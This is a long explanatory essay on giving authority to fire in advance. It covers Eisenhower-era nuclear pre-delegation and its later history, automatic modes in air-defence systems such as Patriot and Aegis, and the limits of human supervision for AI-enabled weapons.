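# Giving authority to fire in advance: nuclear pre-delegation, automatic air defence, and what they show about machine-speed war

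## What does it mean to give authority to fire in advance?

Pre-delegation is a superior's advance permission for a subordinate or a machine to use force when stated conditions hold. Armed forces use it when an attack may leave too little time to ask for orders, or when the person who would give them may be dead or out of contact. During the Cold War, US presidents gave it to a few senior commanders for nuclear weapons, under instructions that Dwight Eisenhower authorised in 1957. Air-defence crews work under a standing form of it, the weapons control status, which sets what they may fire at without asking. Crews can also pass the permission to a machine by switching on a mode in which the weapon fires by itself. The Aegis combat system on warships, the Patriot missile battery on land and the rapid-fire guns that ships use against missiles at close range all have such modes. Militaries now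 have to decide whether to give the same permission to weapons that use artificial intelligence, which could detect a target, decide and fire faster than any person could review the decision.

### How much time there is

If a warship's radar stands 20 metres above the sea and an anti-ship missile flies toward it at a height of 5 metres, the curve of the earth hides the missile until it comes over the horizon. OneSDR's *Radio Horizon Calculator* gives the usual formula for that distance in kilometres as 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), with both heights in metres and an allowance for the way air bends radio waves. In this case the distance is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers it in about 92 seconds. At 900 metres a second, it takes about 31 seconds.

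The actual warning time varies. Radio waves bend differently over the sea depending on place and weather, and Rottier and colleagues (2001) warn that such effects can be critical to a ship's reaction time against fast sea-skimming missiles. Radar echoes from a nearby coast can hide a small missile well after it has crossed the horizon. An aircraft overhead can see much farther than the ship, and according to Zinger, a scheme for using an aircraft to help guide a ship's missiles beyond the ship's own horizon dates back to the mid-1970s. A ship without an aircraft has to plan on about half a minute.

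The crew does not get the whole half-minute either. Boord and Hoffman, in *Missile Defense Problem*, work through a case in which ten seconds pass between detection and launch, during which a missile at the speed of sound travels 3.43 km. The 900-metre-a-second missile would travel 9 km in that time. If the ship's own interceptor also averages 900 metres a second, the two meet a little over 9 km out. If the crew takes another 15 seconds to ask a superior and get an answer, the meeting point moves in to about 2.6 km. That leaves almost no room for a second shot if the first one misses, and at very short range the debris may hit the ship anyway. The same 15 seconds matter much less against the slower missile, which is still 20 km away when the interceptor leaves. Whether there is time to ask therefore depends on the missile's speed, which a crew may not know until the missile is already on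 the screen.

Ousborne concluded in *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993) that US Navy operators would need to manage their weapons through "preestablished doctrine", meaning rules entered beforehand, because they could not count on reacting to the threat in real time. Aegis works on this principle and, according to Watermolen's *The shield of the fleet* (2025), compresses the sequence from detection to engagement into seconds.

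An intercontinental ballistic missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, about twenty times as long as the slower missile in the example and nearly sixty times as long as the faster one. Presidents still gave permission in advance, although half an hour is long enough for a telephone call. That time must cover detecting the missile, judging whether the warning is real, finding the president, making the decision and sending the orders. A call also works only if the president is alive to take it. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) lists surprise alongside speed among the reasons policymakers considered pre-delegation.

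### Permission and who holds it

Before anyone may shoot at an aircraft or missile, someone must hold engagement authority, the right to order a weapon fired at a particular target. Under the US air defence manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), this authority belongs to the commander of the whole joint force. That commander normally delegates it to an area air defence commander, who may pass it on to regional or sector commanders. Passing delegated authority further down the chain of command is called sub-delegation. (A new edition of the manual replaced the 2017 one in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.)

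The manual separates this permission from "commit authority", which lets an officer prepare an engagement, for instance by sending a fighter to intercept or telling a battery to track a target. Firing still requires further approval. A commander may delegate commit authority to the tactical level and keep the authority to fire. The stated reason is to prevent "inadvertent escalation" by a lower command. Waiting for approval takes seconds, but the delay is sometimes deliberate because it keeps a lieutenant from starting a larger war.

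The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their own unit against a hostile act or a clear intention to commit one. The captain in the example therefore needs neither delegated authority nor a call to headquarters to fire at the incoming missile. The delay occurs inside the ship, while the sailor at the console asks the captain whether to fire, and the captain may want to delegate that decision.

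Authority to fire, given in advance, is a limited permission. The Joint Staff J7's *Authorities* (2016), a paper for commanders' staffs, describes authorities as the "left and right limits" within which a person is free to act. It also describes the rules of engagement, the directives on when US forces may fight, as authorising force without ordering it, so people on the spot still decide whether to use it, and their commander's intent may call for restraint. The paper adds that delegating approval down the chain of command speeds up decisions but carries some risk.

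In pre-delegation, a superior decides now that someone else may act later if a condition is met, in circumstances the superior can only guess at. In succession, by contrast, another person takes over the office with all its powers. Feaver and Geers explain that in the nuclear case, the advance instructions stand in for the order the president would presumably have given, and the president remains in office. Revocation is the withdrawal of pre-delegated authority by a new order, an expiry condition written into the permission or a physical switch.

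Governments gave authority to fire in advance long before nuclear weapons or automatic air defence existed. For centuries, naval captains sailed with written orders setting out, in varying detail, what their governments expected of them while no message could reach them.

### Approving a shot and stopping one

The permission may go to a person, or a crew may build it into a machine's settings. A commander who has permission to fire can still decline, because the aircraft on the screen is behaving oddly or because the politics have shifted since morning. A machine in automatic mode fires once its conditions are met, so the permission becomes something close to a standing order. People must therefore exercise all their judgement in advance, when they choose the conditions.

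The Patriot air-defence system shows how narrow the technical difference can be between approving each engagement and giving authority to fire in advance. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of army air-defence systems, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot prepares the engagement but fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. The usual terms for the operator's role are "in the loop" in the first mode and "on the loop" in the second.

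The two modes differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, whether from distraction, doubt or a misread display. In semi-automatic mode no missile is fired, and an attacker may get through. In automatic mode the system fires, and if the target is a friendly aircraft, its crew may die. The operator's task also differs. Approving a shot requires a reason to fire, but an operator who can only stop shots has to find a reason not to fire before the missile launches.

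In the fast-missile example, that second person has perhaps ten seconds to notice a track (the system's record of one detected object), doubt it and act on the doubt. Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight, which adds a little time. *Warfare* (2026), a work on machines that make life-and-death decisions, argues that a person's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine", and that a weapon under supervision differs mostly in degree from one that selects and engages targets alone. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI, summarises a similar view in the ethical literature, that a formal place in the loop is not enough unless the person can understand what the system is doing, follow it as it happens, step in, and answer for the result.

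That seems right about the single shot but too pessimistic about supervision as a whole. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) points out that crews can quickly return both Patriot and Aegis to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. A crew that knows a friendly flight is due in ten minutes can make that change now. The power to stop a machine is very useful minutes ahead, though it helps little in the last seconds.

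Work also distinguishes choosing a target from switching on a weapon that will choose one. A crew chooses the target when it fires a homing torpedo at a particular submarine. By contrast, CAPTOR, a US deep-water mine of 1979, lay anchored to the sea floor, listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo when it heard one, with nobody involved after activation. Designers kept such weapons within bounds by limiting the class of target, the area of search and its duration, but these limits were not always enough. The US military developed and successfully tested LOCAAS, a flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack what it found. Defence officials never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the area grew or the search went on longer.

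### Two reasons, two sets of safeguards

A superior may pre-delegate because subordinates may not have time to ask for permission, or because there may be nobody left to ask. These are separate problems, and a safeguard that works for one can be useless or harmful for the other, but writers often mention them together. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), for example, notes in a single sentence that an autonomous military system may act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene.

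When there is too little time to ask for approval, the superior is alive and in contact but too slow to approve each shot. The superior can still do almost everything else: set the conditions for firing, withhold permission until a crisis begins, monitor its use, and cancel it when the danger passes. A coded lock on the weapon won't delay the shot if headquarters releases the code before the attack. The weak point is the conditions for firing, because if they describe an attacker badly, the weapon will fire at something that isn't one and nobody will have time to check.

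Software security has a close parallel in cyber-defences that must act faster than anyone can consult a person. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes to move the human decision "upstream", so that an accountable person sets an envelope of actions that the machine may take at speed, and people audit them afterwards. The organisation must be able to reverse any action inside the envelope soon enough to tolerate a mistake, for example by putting a quarantined computer back on the network. A missile hit on an aircraft cannot be reversed, so a weapon's envelope has to rely on other limits on what it may shoot at, where and for how long.

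Nearly all of this is reversed when the superior may be dead or cut off, because nobody above can watch, cancel or supply a code. Feaver and Geers argue that a lock whose code is held in the capital would defeat the purpose, since the permission exists for when the capital cannot be reached. The commander must therefore hold everything needed for a valid launch order, and so could also make an invalid one look genuine to everyone further down. Safety then depends on whom the president trusts, how anyone establishes that contact has really been lost, and a rule that the authority lapses when contact returns. The commander may at least have time to spend an hour trying other lines and to insist that a second officer agree, precautions that would be impractical against a missile 31 seconds away.

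A unit that loses contact with headquarters may also be unable to tell whether the cause is a broken transmitter, enemy jamming or the destruction of the headquarters. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have air-defence units begin "autonomous operation", in which the unit commander takes full responsibility for engaging hostile targets, only after losing all communications with higher echelons. An enemy who can jam every channel can still create that condition. Relying on the link instead also carries risk. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that a weapon which needs continual observation and the possibility of immediate intervention gives an adversary more ways to attack it, such as electronic warfare.

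The hard case is a fast attack with a dead radio, when both reasons for giving authority in advance apply. There is no time to involve a second officer or spend an hour trying other lines, and superiors cannot get through to cancel the permission. The only checks left are those people wrote into the permission beforehand.

### Five questions for every case

Feaver and Geers ask how far down the chain of command nuclear pre-delegation should go, how much latitude it should leave and how control should return to civilians. These are some of the questions to ask about any grant of authority to fire in advance. The full list has five, and they apply to people and machines alike.

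1. Who holds the authority? It may be a named general, whoever is on watch, or the settings of a machine, and the holder may or may not be free to pass it on.
2. What triggers it? An attack under way, a warning of one, a lost connection and a track with a certain speed and heading are very different triggers, and somebody or something has to judge that the trigger has occurred.
3. What does it cover? This takes in the weapons, the targets, the area and the period.
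4. What physically enables or blocks it? A general with written permission and no code cannot fire, while a crew with a working weapon and no permission can. In 2003 Patriot units in Iraq left the system in automatic mode and put their launchers on standby, so that, as Hawley describes it, nothing could leave until someone made a launcher ready again.
5. What ends it? The answer may be an order, a date, restored contact or a switch, and an ending that looks clear on paper may be hard to carry out in a crisis.

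The naval captain and the CAPTOR mine are a useful first comparison. The captain holds the authority in person, acts when events match the written orders, and may do what those orders allow. The captain has guns and a crew, and nothing blocks their use. The authority ends with a new dispatch or the voyage home. The mine's authority is built into its circuits. It responds to the sound of a hostile submarine but not to surface ships, and once a crew has placed and activated it, it can fire without anyone's involvement. Friendly submarines were safe because their crews knew where the minefields were and stayed away.

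## How did US presidents let commanders use nuclear weapons without asking?

In 1948 the National Security Council, the president's advisory body on defence and foreign policy, adopted a rule that only the president would decide whether to use atomic weapons in war. Harry Truman had told his defence secretary that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. Dwight Eisenhower kept the rule when he took office in 1953, but by 1956 he had begun making exceptions.

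Scholars learned of the exceptions in the early 1980s, but the government released almost none of the text until 1998. Much of what it has released since came after appeals by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. Censors removed long passages, so the best evidence for several clauses is a summary or notes from a meeting where officials argued over a draft.

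### Air defence first

At a council meeting in February 1956, Eisenhower asked his advisers whether a field commander who saw enemy bombers on radar, about to attack, would not use every weapon he had. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) explains that the United States then had almost no early warning and no efficient way to get a nuclear order from the president to the forces. On 15 March, Eisenhower approved a new sentence in the government's basic security policy, which left it to the president to determine "such authorization as may be given in advance". The historian Alex Wellerstein treats the sentence as a hint of pre-delegation in the notes to *The President and the Bomb*, an online collection of documents.

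The first grant followed a month later, on 18 or 19 April 1956 (official papers give different dates). It let air-defence forces use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft over the United States, its territories and the coastal zones where approaching aircraft had to identify themselves. The forces put it into practice under interception rules dated 7 December 1956. According to a later White House summary, excerpted by the National Security Archive, Eisenhower considered the decision "a very much less serious matter" when the weapons would hit only military forces.

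On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader document, the "Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" ("expenditure" was the military word for use). The State and Defense Departments had been exchanging drafts since January. A week before the signing, Smith and Bowie (1957), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept that the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, could act alone if a nuclear attack cut him off from the president.

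James Lay, the council's executive secretary, set out the contents the following year in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. The authorization repeated the air-defence permission and added three others. Commanders could use nuclear weapons to counter an attack on the United States by sea, to defend American forces abroad or in international waters against the "Sino-Soviet Bloc" (the communist states allied with Moscow or Beijing), and to retaliate if a nuclear attack struck the continental United States.

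None of the new permissions took effect that day, because Eisenhower had made them conditional on detailed instructions that the Defense Department would write, the State Department would accept and he would approve. That took until the end of 1959, so for two and a half years the only pre-delegation in force was the one for air defence.

### The drafting disputes

Eisenhower, Dulles and Pentagon officials met on 27 June 1958 to settle questions that the departments could not resolve. Burr (2001) describes the record of the meeting in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. Eisenhower thought that handing authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", but accepted that the need for speed might require "greater delegation". Dulles thought the instructions were bound to leak, and that allied governments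 would then try to restrict the use of the weapons or even expel American forces. Eisenhower answered that only six or seven top commanders would read them, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

The State Department also wanted the authority abroad to depend on agreements with the countries where American forces were stationed. Eisenhower agreed, but in the same decision he had the department review those agreements and seek changes to any that impeded American forces in defending themselves, so renegotiation could loosen the limit. Lay noticed that the draft that came back in August loosened it further. One paragraph had originally required the consent of the country concerned, but now required only respect for "applicable agreements or understandings, if any".

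Lay found several phrases in that draft that would allow more than anybody intended. The draft defined an attack as an assault so large that it put the country's security, or major American forces, in "immediate and vital" danger, yet one of its examples was a single submarine trying to enter a major American port submerged. It also let a commander assume that any unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Sino-Soviet Bloc. Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country, which was a reasonable question because US marines had landed in Lebanon that July. Finally, the draft allowed nuclear weapons against "all elements of the attacking forces", including those inside bloc territory. Lay pointed out that with long-range weapons this could amount to retaliation, which the authorization allowed only after a nuclear attack on the United States.

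Eisenhower also had doubts when officials brought him a revised text on 19 December 1958. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that he asked whether the instructions applied only if the enemy used nuclear weapons. Gordon Gray, his national security adviser, replied that they covered any attack, "nuclear or non-nuclear", that threatened to destroy US forces overseas. Eisenhower then asked whether, if an enemy submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, the commander would suddenly decide that he must destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet.

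Eisenhower also brought up the USS *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank on a Chinese river in 1937. The United States had not gone to war over it, and he did not want a commander to treat such an incident as a major attack. If China attacked, he could imagine hitting the bases that threatened American forces, but not the inland city of Chungking "with big weapons". Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, assured him that the text set out only principles and that each commander's instructions would deal with such contingencies. Eisenhower did not pursue the point and kept the letter for further study.

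Earlier in the same meeting he had approved a plan to disperse nuclear weapons so that field commanders could reach them more easily. He said he felt an "increasing lack of control" over the weapons. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, conceded that dispersal reduced control but argued that weapons kept elsewhere might not arrive in time. Commanders were therefore getting the weapons along with permission to use them. Coded locks, which could have let commanders hold the weapons without being able to fire them on their own, came later.

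By early 1959, Eisenhower had approved the general text of the instructions, subject to revision, and he kept tightening it. In a letter of 2 November 1959, he told Thomas Gates, the new deputy defence secretary, that he wanted to avoid "giving license" to the Pentagon and the commanders. He asked to approve any supplementary guidance, and he had Gates meet the commanders to make sure they were of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the instructions. The Joint Chiefs issued separate instructions to individual commanders around the end of the year, and revisions to the general text continued until 12 May 1960.

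### What the instructions allowed

The Joint Chiefs told the head of Strategic Air Command that certain commanders could use nuclear weapons when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or a successor. This condition came first and governed everything else in the instructions. It appears in *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the least censored of the three sets of instructions that the State Department has printed. The next paragraph of the memorandum explains that an attack might disrupt communications. It also requires each commander to make sure that he does not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and ends the authority once he can reach the president again.

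"Urgency of time and circumstances" covers both of the usual reasons for pre-delegation, that there may be too little time to ask or nobody left to ask. The specific permissions mostly separated the two. The permission for air defence addressed the lack of time. For retaliation after an attack on the United States, the Joint Chiefs assumed that the president would know as much about the attack as the Pentagon did, and they reserved the decision to him unless communication had become impossible. The permission to defend forces overseas allowed for either reason, which made it the loosest of the three.

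**Who held it.** The Joint Chiefs called the holders "Authorizing Commanders". They included the heads of Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command, among others. The 1957 authorization had allowed the authority to go further down where necessary, to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. At the December 1958 meeting, according to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower did not want even an officer such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe to receive it without his specific approval. (Sub-delegation nevertheless became an issue in the Pacific.)

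The permissions varied by command. Strategic Air Command's instructions listed three: defence of the United States against attack by sea, defence of forces abroad, and retaliation. The visible part of the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* lists only the last two, both subject to any agreements with the countries concerned.

Burr's summary of the general text lists the attacks that could justify a nuclear reply: a submarine missile launch against the United States; an attack on a "major U.S. force" by missiles, bombers or fighters; a major assault by Sino-Soviet forces on an area abroad that major American forces occupied; and a nuclear attack on the United States itself. The drafters included strafing, the machine-gunning of targets from low-flying aircraft, among the attacks on a major force.

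Burr concludes that commanders could use the weapons only if American territory or major forces were in danger of destruction. That was plainly what Eisenhower wanted, but the listed attacks included strafing, which seldom destroys a fleet or an army. The restraint therefore depended on the word "major". *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Wellerstein, 2020) describes a draft of February 1957 that ruled out nuclear weapons against a minor attack or in defence of "minor United States forces". The definition of an attack that Lay quoted in 1958 also relied on "major", without giving a number of ships or soldiers. Eisenhower had asked almost exactly this question, whether a carrier hit by two torpedoes was a major force under attack, and was told that later instructions would deal with it. The pages that might show whether they did are still secret.

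The 1957 draft allowed commanders to use only the "size and numbers of weapons" necessary, and only against necessary military targets. They had to report any use to the president immediately. Gray told Eisenhower in December 1958 that a reply to an attack overseas would be limited to removing the local threat. In the final instructions, the Joint Chiefs restricted nuclear weapons to "circumstances of grave necessity" and called for particularly strict control. The exact limits are mostly missing. In the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the censor has removed the rest of the sentences that begin "You may expend nuclear weapons" and "you may not expend nuclear weapons for".

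McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, gave a better guide to the targets in a summary he wrote in September 1964. If Soviet forces attacked the United States, commanders were authorised to launch a strategic attack on the Soviet Union. If Soviet forces attacked American forces overseas, commanders could strike the hostile forces but not the Soviet Union. In both cases a commander first had to make "every effort" to consult the president that was consistent with preserving his command. He had more latitude against bombers in the upper atmosphere or submarines on the high seas, where he could decide for himself that reaching the president would take too long.

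Eisenhower insisted that a commander must know that a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred before retaliating. The Atlantic commander had to identify every possible means of communication in advance and try them. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communication was impossible. The surrounding text is blacked out, so he may have had other checks to make, but the visible sentence let him treat silence as evidence of an attack. He also had to warn the crews of any retaliating bombers that they might be recalled before they reached their targets, a precaution that was possible with aircraft but not with ballistic missiles.

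### A conventional attack in West Germany

The rules for forces overseas did not depend on whether the enemy had used nuclear weapons, so a conventional battle could have brought them into effect. Burr gives the example of a sudden invasion of West Germany, and the declassified rules show part of how the decision would have been made.

Suppose that in 1960 Soviet and East German divisions cross into West Germany with tanks and artillery and start to overrun the American forces there. This is a major assault on an area that major American forces occupy, so it meets the condition for the American general in charge of the European Command to use his advance authority. He must try to consult the president, but he can act without an answer if the lines are down or if he judges that his army will collapse before one comes. He may then use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, in the amount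 needed to remove the local threat, as long as he respects any US agreements with West Germany. Quarles had told Eisenhower that commanders could pursue an attacker into any territory except the Soviet Union, so the general can presumably strike targets in East Germany or Poland. He can strike Soviet territory only if the United States is also under attack.

A general could thus have begun a nuclear war in Europe while the president was alive, unhurt and in Washington. Eisenhower had reservations about nuclear replies to conventional attacks, but he accepted them in this case. NATO was already planning to use nuclear weapons early in any large war in central Europe. According to Burr, Eisenhower tolerated the risk because he did not believe Soviet leaders would make decisions that destroyed their own country.

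The ban on striking Soviet territory was a serious attempt to keep such a war from spreading, but it could work only if Soviet leaders accepted nuclear explosions among their armies in Germany as a local matter. They publicly rejected any idea of limited nuclear war.

### What Kennedy kept

Shortly before John F. Kennedy's inauguration, a White House aide showed him a booklet with information on the instructions, according to Burr (2025). Ten days into the new presidency, Bundy warned him in writing that the instructions could let a lower-ranking officer "start the thermonuclear holocaust" without asking anyone. That might happen if Soviet forces made a large military move and the officer had no way to contact Kennedy. Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

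Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had turned against pre-delegation by January 1963. He told other officials that it was "not in the US interest", because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) suggests that the Cuban crisis may have persuaded him, since the Air Force had made the mistake of test-firing an intercontinental missile during it. Fourteen months later he nonetheless recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve updated instructions. Johnson did so on 26 March 1964, on the understanding that they were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

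That autumn, Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, brought up pre-delegation in the campaign. Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement, in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

### Furtherance

By 1964 the instructions were code-named Furtherance. That year's version covered a surprise attack in which nuclear explosions on American soil had been confirmed and nobody could reach the president or a successor. Commanders could then launch an all-out attack on the whole Sino-Soviet Bloc, including countries that had taken no part in the attack. In a note from the time, published by the National Security Archive (2018), General Andrew Goodpaster, director of the Joint Staff, defined the bloc as all the communist states allied with Moscow or Beijing, excluding only Yugoslavia.

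By then the planners knew that the Soviet Union and China had quarrelled. The main nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, already allowed a president to attack one and spare the other. Furtherance did not give commanders that choice, so if the president had been killed, his advance instructions would have required them to attack both. Burr has found no explanation for why this lasted another four years. One likely reason is that very few people were allowed to read the instructions, so few could notice that they were out of date.

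Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, proposed three changes at a White House meeting on 14 October 1968. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting with Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford* (1968) give them briefly:

1. The former orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. Under the new ones the response could go to either country, and it could be limited, in case the attack was small or accidental.
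2. Commanders would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons, whereas the existing plan called for nuclear ones.
3. Commanders would receive two documents where there had been one. The second was a summary of nuclear agreements with foreign countries.

Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs in the room agreed to the changes, and Johnson approved them the next day. Under the second change, the general in the West German example could no longer have responded to tanks with nuclear weapons on his own authority.

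Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, takes the notes to mean that before 1968 even a conventional attack would have brought a full-scale nuclear strike on both countries. That probably goes too far. Clifford made one point about a full response and another about a nuclear one, and he did not say that they were the same. Four years earlier, Bundy had told Johnson that the reply to an attack on forces overseas could not be directed at the Soviet Union. It is also uncertain how automatic the response was. Clifford spoke of what the old plan "ordered", but the 1959 instructions let commanders decide whether to respond. The 1964 version of Furtherance would settle both points, but the government has released it with nearly everything blacked out.

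### After 1968

The papers passed to Richard Nixon's staff, and no public record shows whether he changed the instructions. They outlasted his presidency. On the afternoon he was sworn in, 9 August 1974, Gerald Ford sent the defence secretary a memorandum putting into effect instructions for using nuclear weapons in a national emergency. The State Department's *Editorial Note* traces these procedures to Eisenhower.

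Accounts of the later history come from researchers and former officials. Nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair of the Brookings Institution concluded that pre-delegation continued through at least the late 1980s. Knight-Boyle writes that presidents narrowed it step by step and then eliminated it. The last formal grant of authority appears to have ended in 1992. It had allowed the head of the North American air-defence command to use low-yield weapons to defend the United States or Canada, under severe restrictions and only after repeated attempts to reach the civilian leadership. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told her that officials had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications had also made pre-delegation less useful, because a president was now more likely to hear of an attack in time and get an order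 out.

No president has published an order that ends the practice, and much of the older record is still secret. The missing material includes several full pages of each commander's instructions from 1959 and the date the 1968 changes took effect. When a declassification panel released the Eisenhower text in 2001, the Defense Department apparently resisted full disclosure, arguing that parts related to war plans still in effect. That may mean only that some old targets or procedures had survived.

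Official statements also leave open whether any commander can use nuclear weapons today without asking the president. The Congressional Research Service describes the president as having sole authority over their use, which is also the government's stated policy. But that was the policy in 1964 too, when Furtherance was in force. The two were compatible because, according to a study reproduced in *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (The President and the Bomb), the president alone holds the authority but may delegate it to officers in the chain of command "virtually without limitation". Knight-Boyle's conclusion that nobody below the president holds such permission today is probably right, but the documents that could confirm it are not public.

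## What kept nuclear pre-delegation in check, and how could it be withdrawn?

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and must never go off by accident or without a valid order. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma, because measures that help meet one demand tend to make the other harder to meet. Spreading weapons over more bases, for example, makes it harder for an enemy to destroy them all but easier for a thief or a rogue officer to get hold of one. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, civilian control, and call the result a trilemma. Civilian control is a stricter requirement than "never", because a general who answers a real attack under valid advance orders is acting with authority, even though no civilian has looked at that attack and decided that it was worth a nuclear war.

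Pre-delegation helps with "always" at the expense of the other two. While discussing the draft instructions in June 1958, Eisenhower, a former general, cited the Prussian theorist Clausewitz's view that war is a political act and said that "we must expect the civil authorities to seek control". He approved the instructions anyway and relied on rules to limit the danger. None of the rules the government has released required a physical barrier between a commander and his weapons.

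### Rules on paper

Only six or seven people could read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had kept them secret. This kept the text from allied governments for more than twenty years and limited the number of officers who might think they had permission to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower still had no way to know from this what a commander did after reading the instructions. A commander who had shown the document to nobody could sign the certificate truthfully and still write his own orders telling subordinates what to do if they lost touch with him.

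Secrecy also undermined one purpose of pre-delegation, which was to deter an attack on the president. An enemy who thinks that killing the president will prevent American nuclear retaliation has a reason to try it, but loses that reason if it learns that generals can fire without him. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans around 1960 and later leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, called this the "Strangelove Paradox", according to a book review from the Independent Institute. Feaver and Geers see more of a trade-off, since an enemy who knew the details could look for ways to defeat the system. They also point out that presidential delegations of authority belong in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and that the nuclear ones never appeared there.

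Gates's briefings could settle what a vague word such as "major" meant. But officers change posts and presidents leave office, as Eisenhower did about a year after the instructions went out. Feaver and Geers warn that politicians and officers come to understand the doctrine differently over time.

The duty to confirm an attack on the United States before retaliating guarded against retaliation based on a rumour or a single dead radio. It was much weaker when a false alarm coincided with a communications failure, because the Atlantic commander could treat silence on every line as confirmation. In the WhoWhatWhy interview *Daniel Ellsberg on Nuclear War* (2017), Ellsberg mentions a flock of geese and radar echoes from the moon that looked like incoming attacks. In 1979 somebody put a training tape into the live warning system, which then displayed a full Soviet attack. Ellsberg told The Real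 News Network that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was about to telephone Carter when he learned in another call that the alarm was false. A commander using his advance authority might not have had a working telephone to receive such a call.

The 1957 draft required any use to be reported at once, but it is uncertain whether that duty survived into the final instructions. The State Department's published version of the Atlantic commander's instructions contains a clause beginning "Any expenditure of nuclear weapons pursuant to these instructions", but the censor has removed the rest. A report could not have prevented the first explosion, but it might have let a president stop a second or explain the first to Moscow, if the communication lines whose failure had justified firing were working again.

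### Calling off an attack

Bombers took hours to reach the Soviet Union, so a president who regained contact might still have had time to stop them. Under a procedure called positive control, or fail-safe, crews took off on warning, flew to a holding point and circled there. They came home unless they received an order to attack, so a crew whose radio failed would not attack.

Once a bomber crew had received the order to attack, it would fly on even if its radio failed. Ellsberg says he knew from his work in the Pacific and with Strategic Air Command that no authenticated order to stop existed. The official explanation was that the Soviets might learn the stop code and use it to turn the bombers around. Air Force officers gave him a different reason, which was that the president might lose his nerve or accept a Soviet surrender while the bombers were still in the air.

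Ellsberg's claim that nobody could properly recall bombers once they had the order to attack is hard to reconcile with the instructions to the Atlantic commander, who had to warn his crews that they might be recalled before they reached the target area. The warning may have applied only to aircraft still waiting for that order, although its wording seems to cover aircraft well beyond that point.

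Missiles could not be recalled after launch. Minuteman, a solid-fuelled intercontinental missile, could leave its silo within seconds of an order, whereas earlier liquid-fuelled missiles took up to 15 minutes. A history published by the National Security Archive notes that positive control was impossible for such a weapon. Engineers could have fitted a device to destroy it in flight, as they do on test missiles. Ellsberg says that operational missiles do not carry one, again for fear that an enemy would learn the signal that triggers it.

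The expiry clause instead ended the permission itself. In the general text that Burr published, the authority was "effective only until it is possible" to communicate with the president or another person empowered to act for him. Nobody had to send a cancellation, which mattered because the rule was meant for a day when messages might not arrive. The clause could stop a commander from ordering a second wave, but it did nothing about weapons already on their way, and the commander himself judged whether contact had returned. He might also have had to judge whom he was talking to. If a caller claimed to be the secretary of agriculture and the new president, the commander needed to know whether the officials ahead of him in the line of succession were dead. Feaver and Geers expect that returning control to civilians, though simple in theory, would be difficult in a fast-moving crisis.

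In peacetime, a president could withdraw the authority at any time by telling the commanders. According to Feaver and Geers, the United States reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the provisions it had made in the 1950s. If only six or seven commanders held the authority, withdrawing it would take an afternoon. It would be much harder if they had delegated it to others, because the president would not know whom to tell.

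### Authority passed down in the Pacific

Reports that this happened trace back to Ellsberg, who was then an analyst at RAND, a research organisation funded mainly by the Air Force. In the autumn of 1959, as he recounts in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, RAND lent him to a task force studying nuclear command and control for Admiral Harry Felt, the head of the Pacific Command. *U.S. Military Planned First Strike on Every City in Russia and China* (2017) quotes his finding that Felt had delegated authority to the Seventh Fleet and "down to various commanders", who had delegated it further. Felt had the same motive as Eisenhower. Contact failed for part of every day, both between Washington and Felt and between Felt and the fleet, according to notes on a talk by Ellsberg in the Foresight Institute's *Nuclear Risks*.

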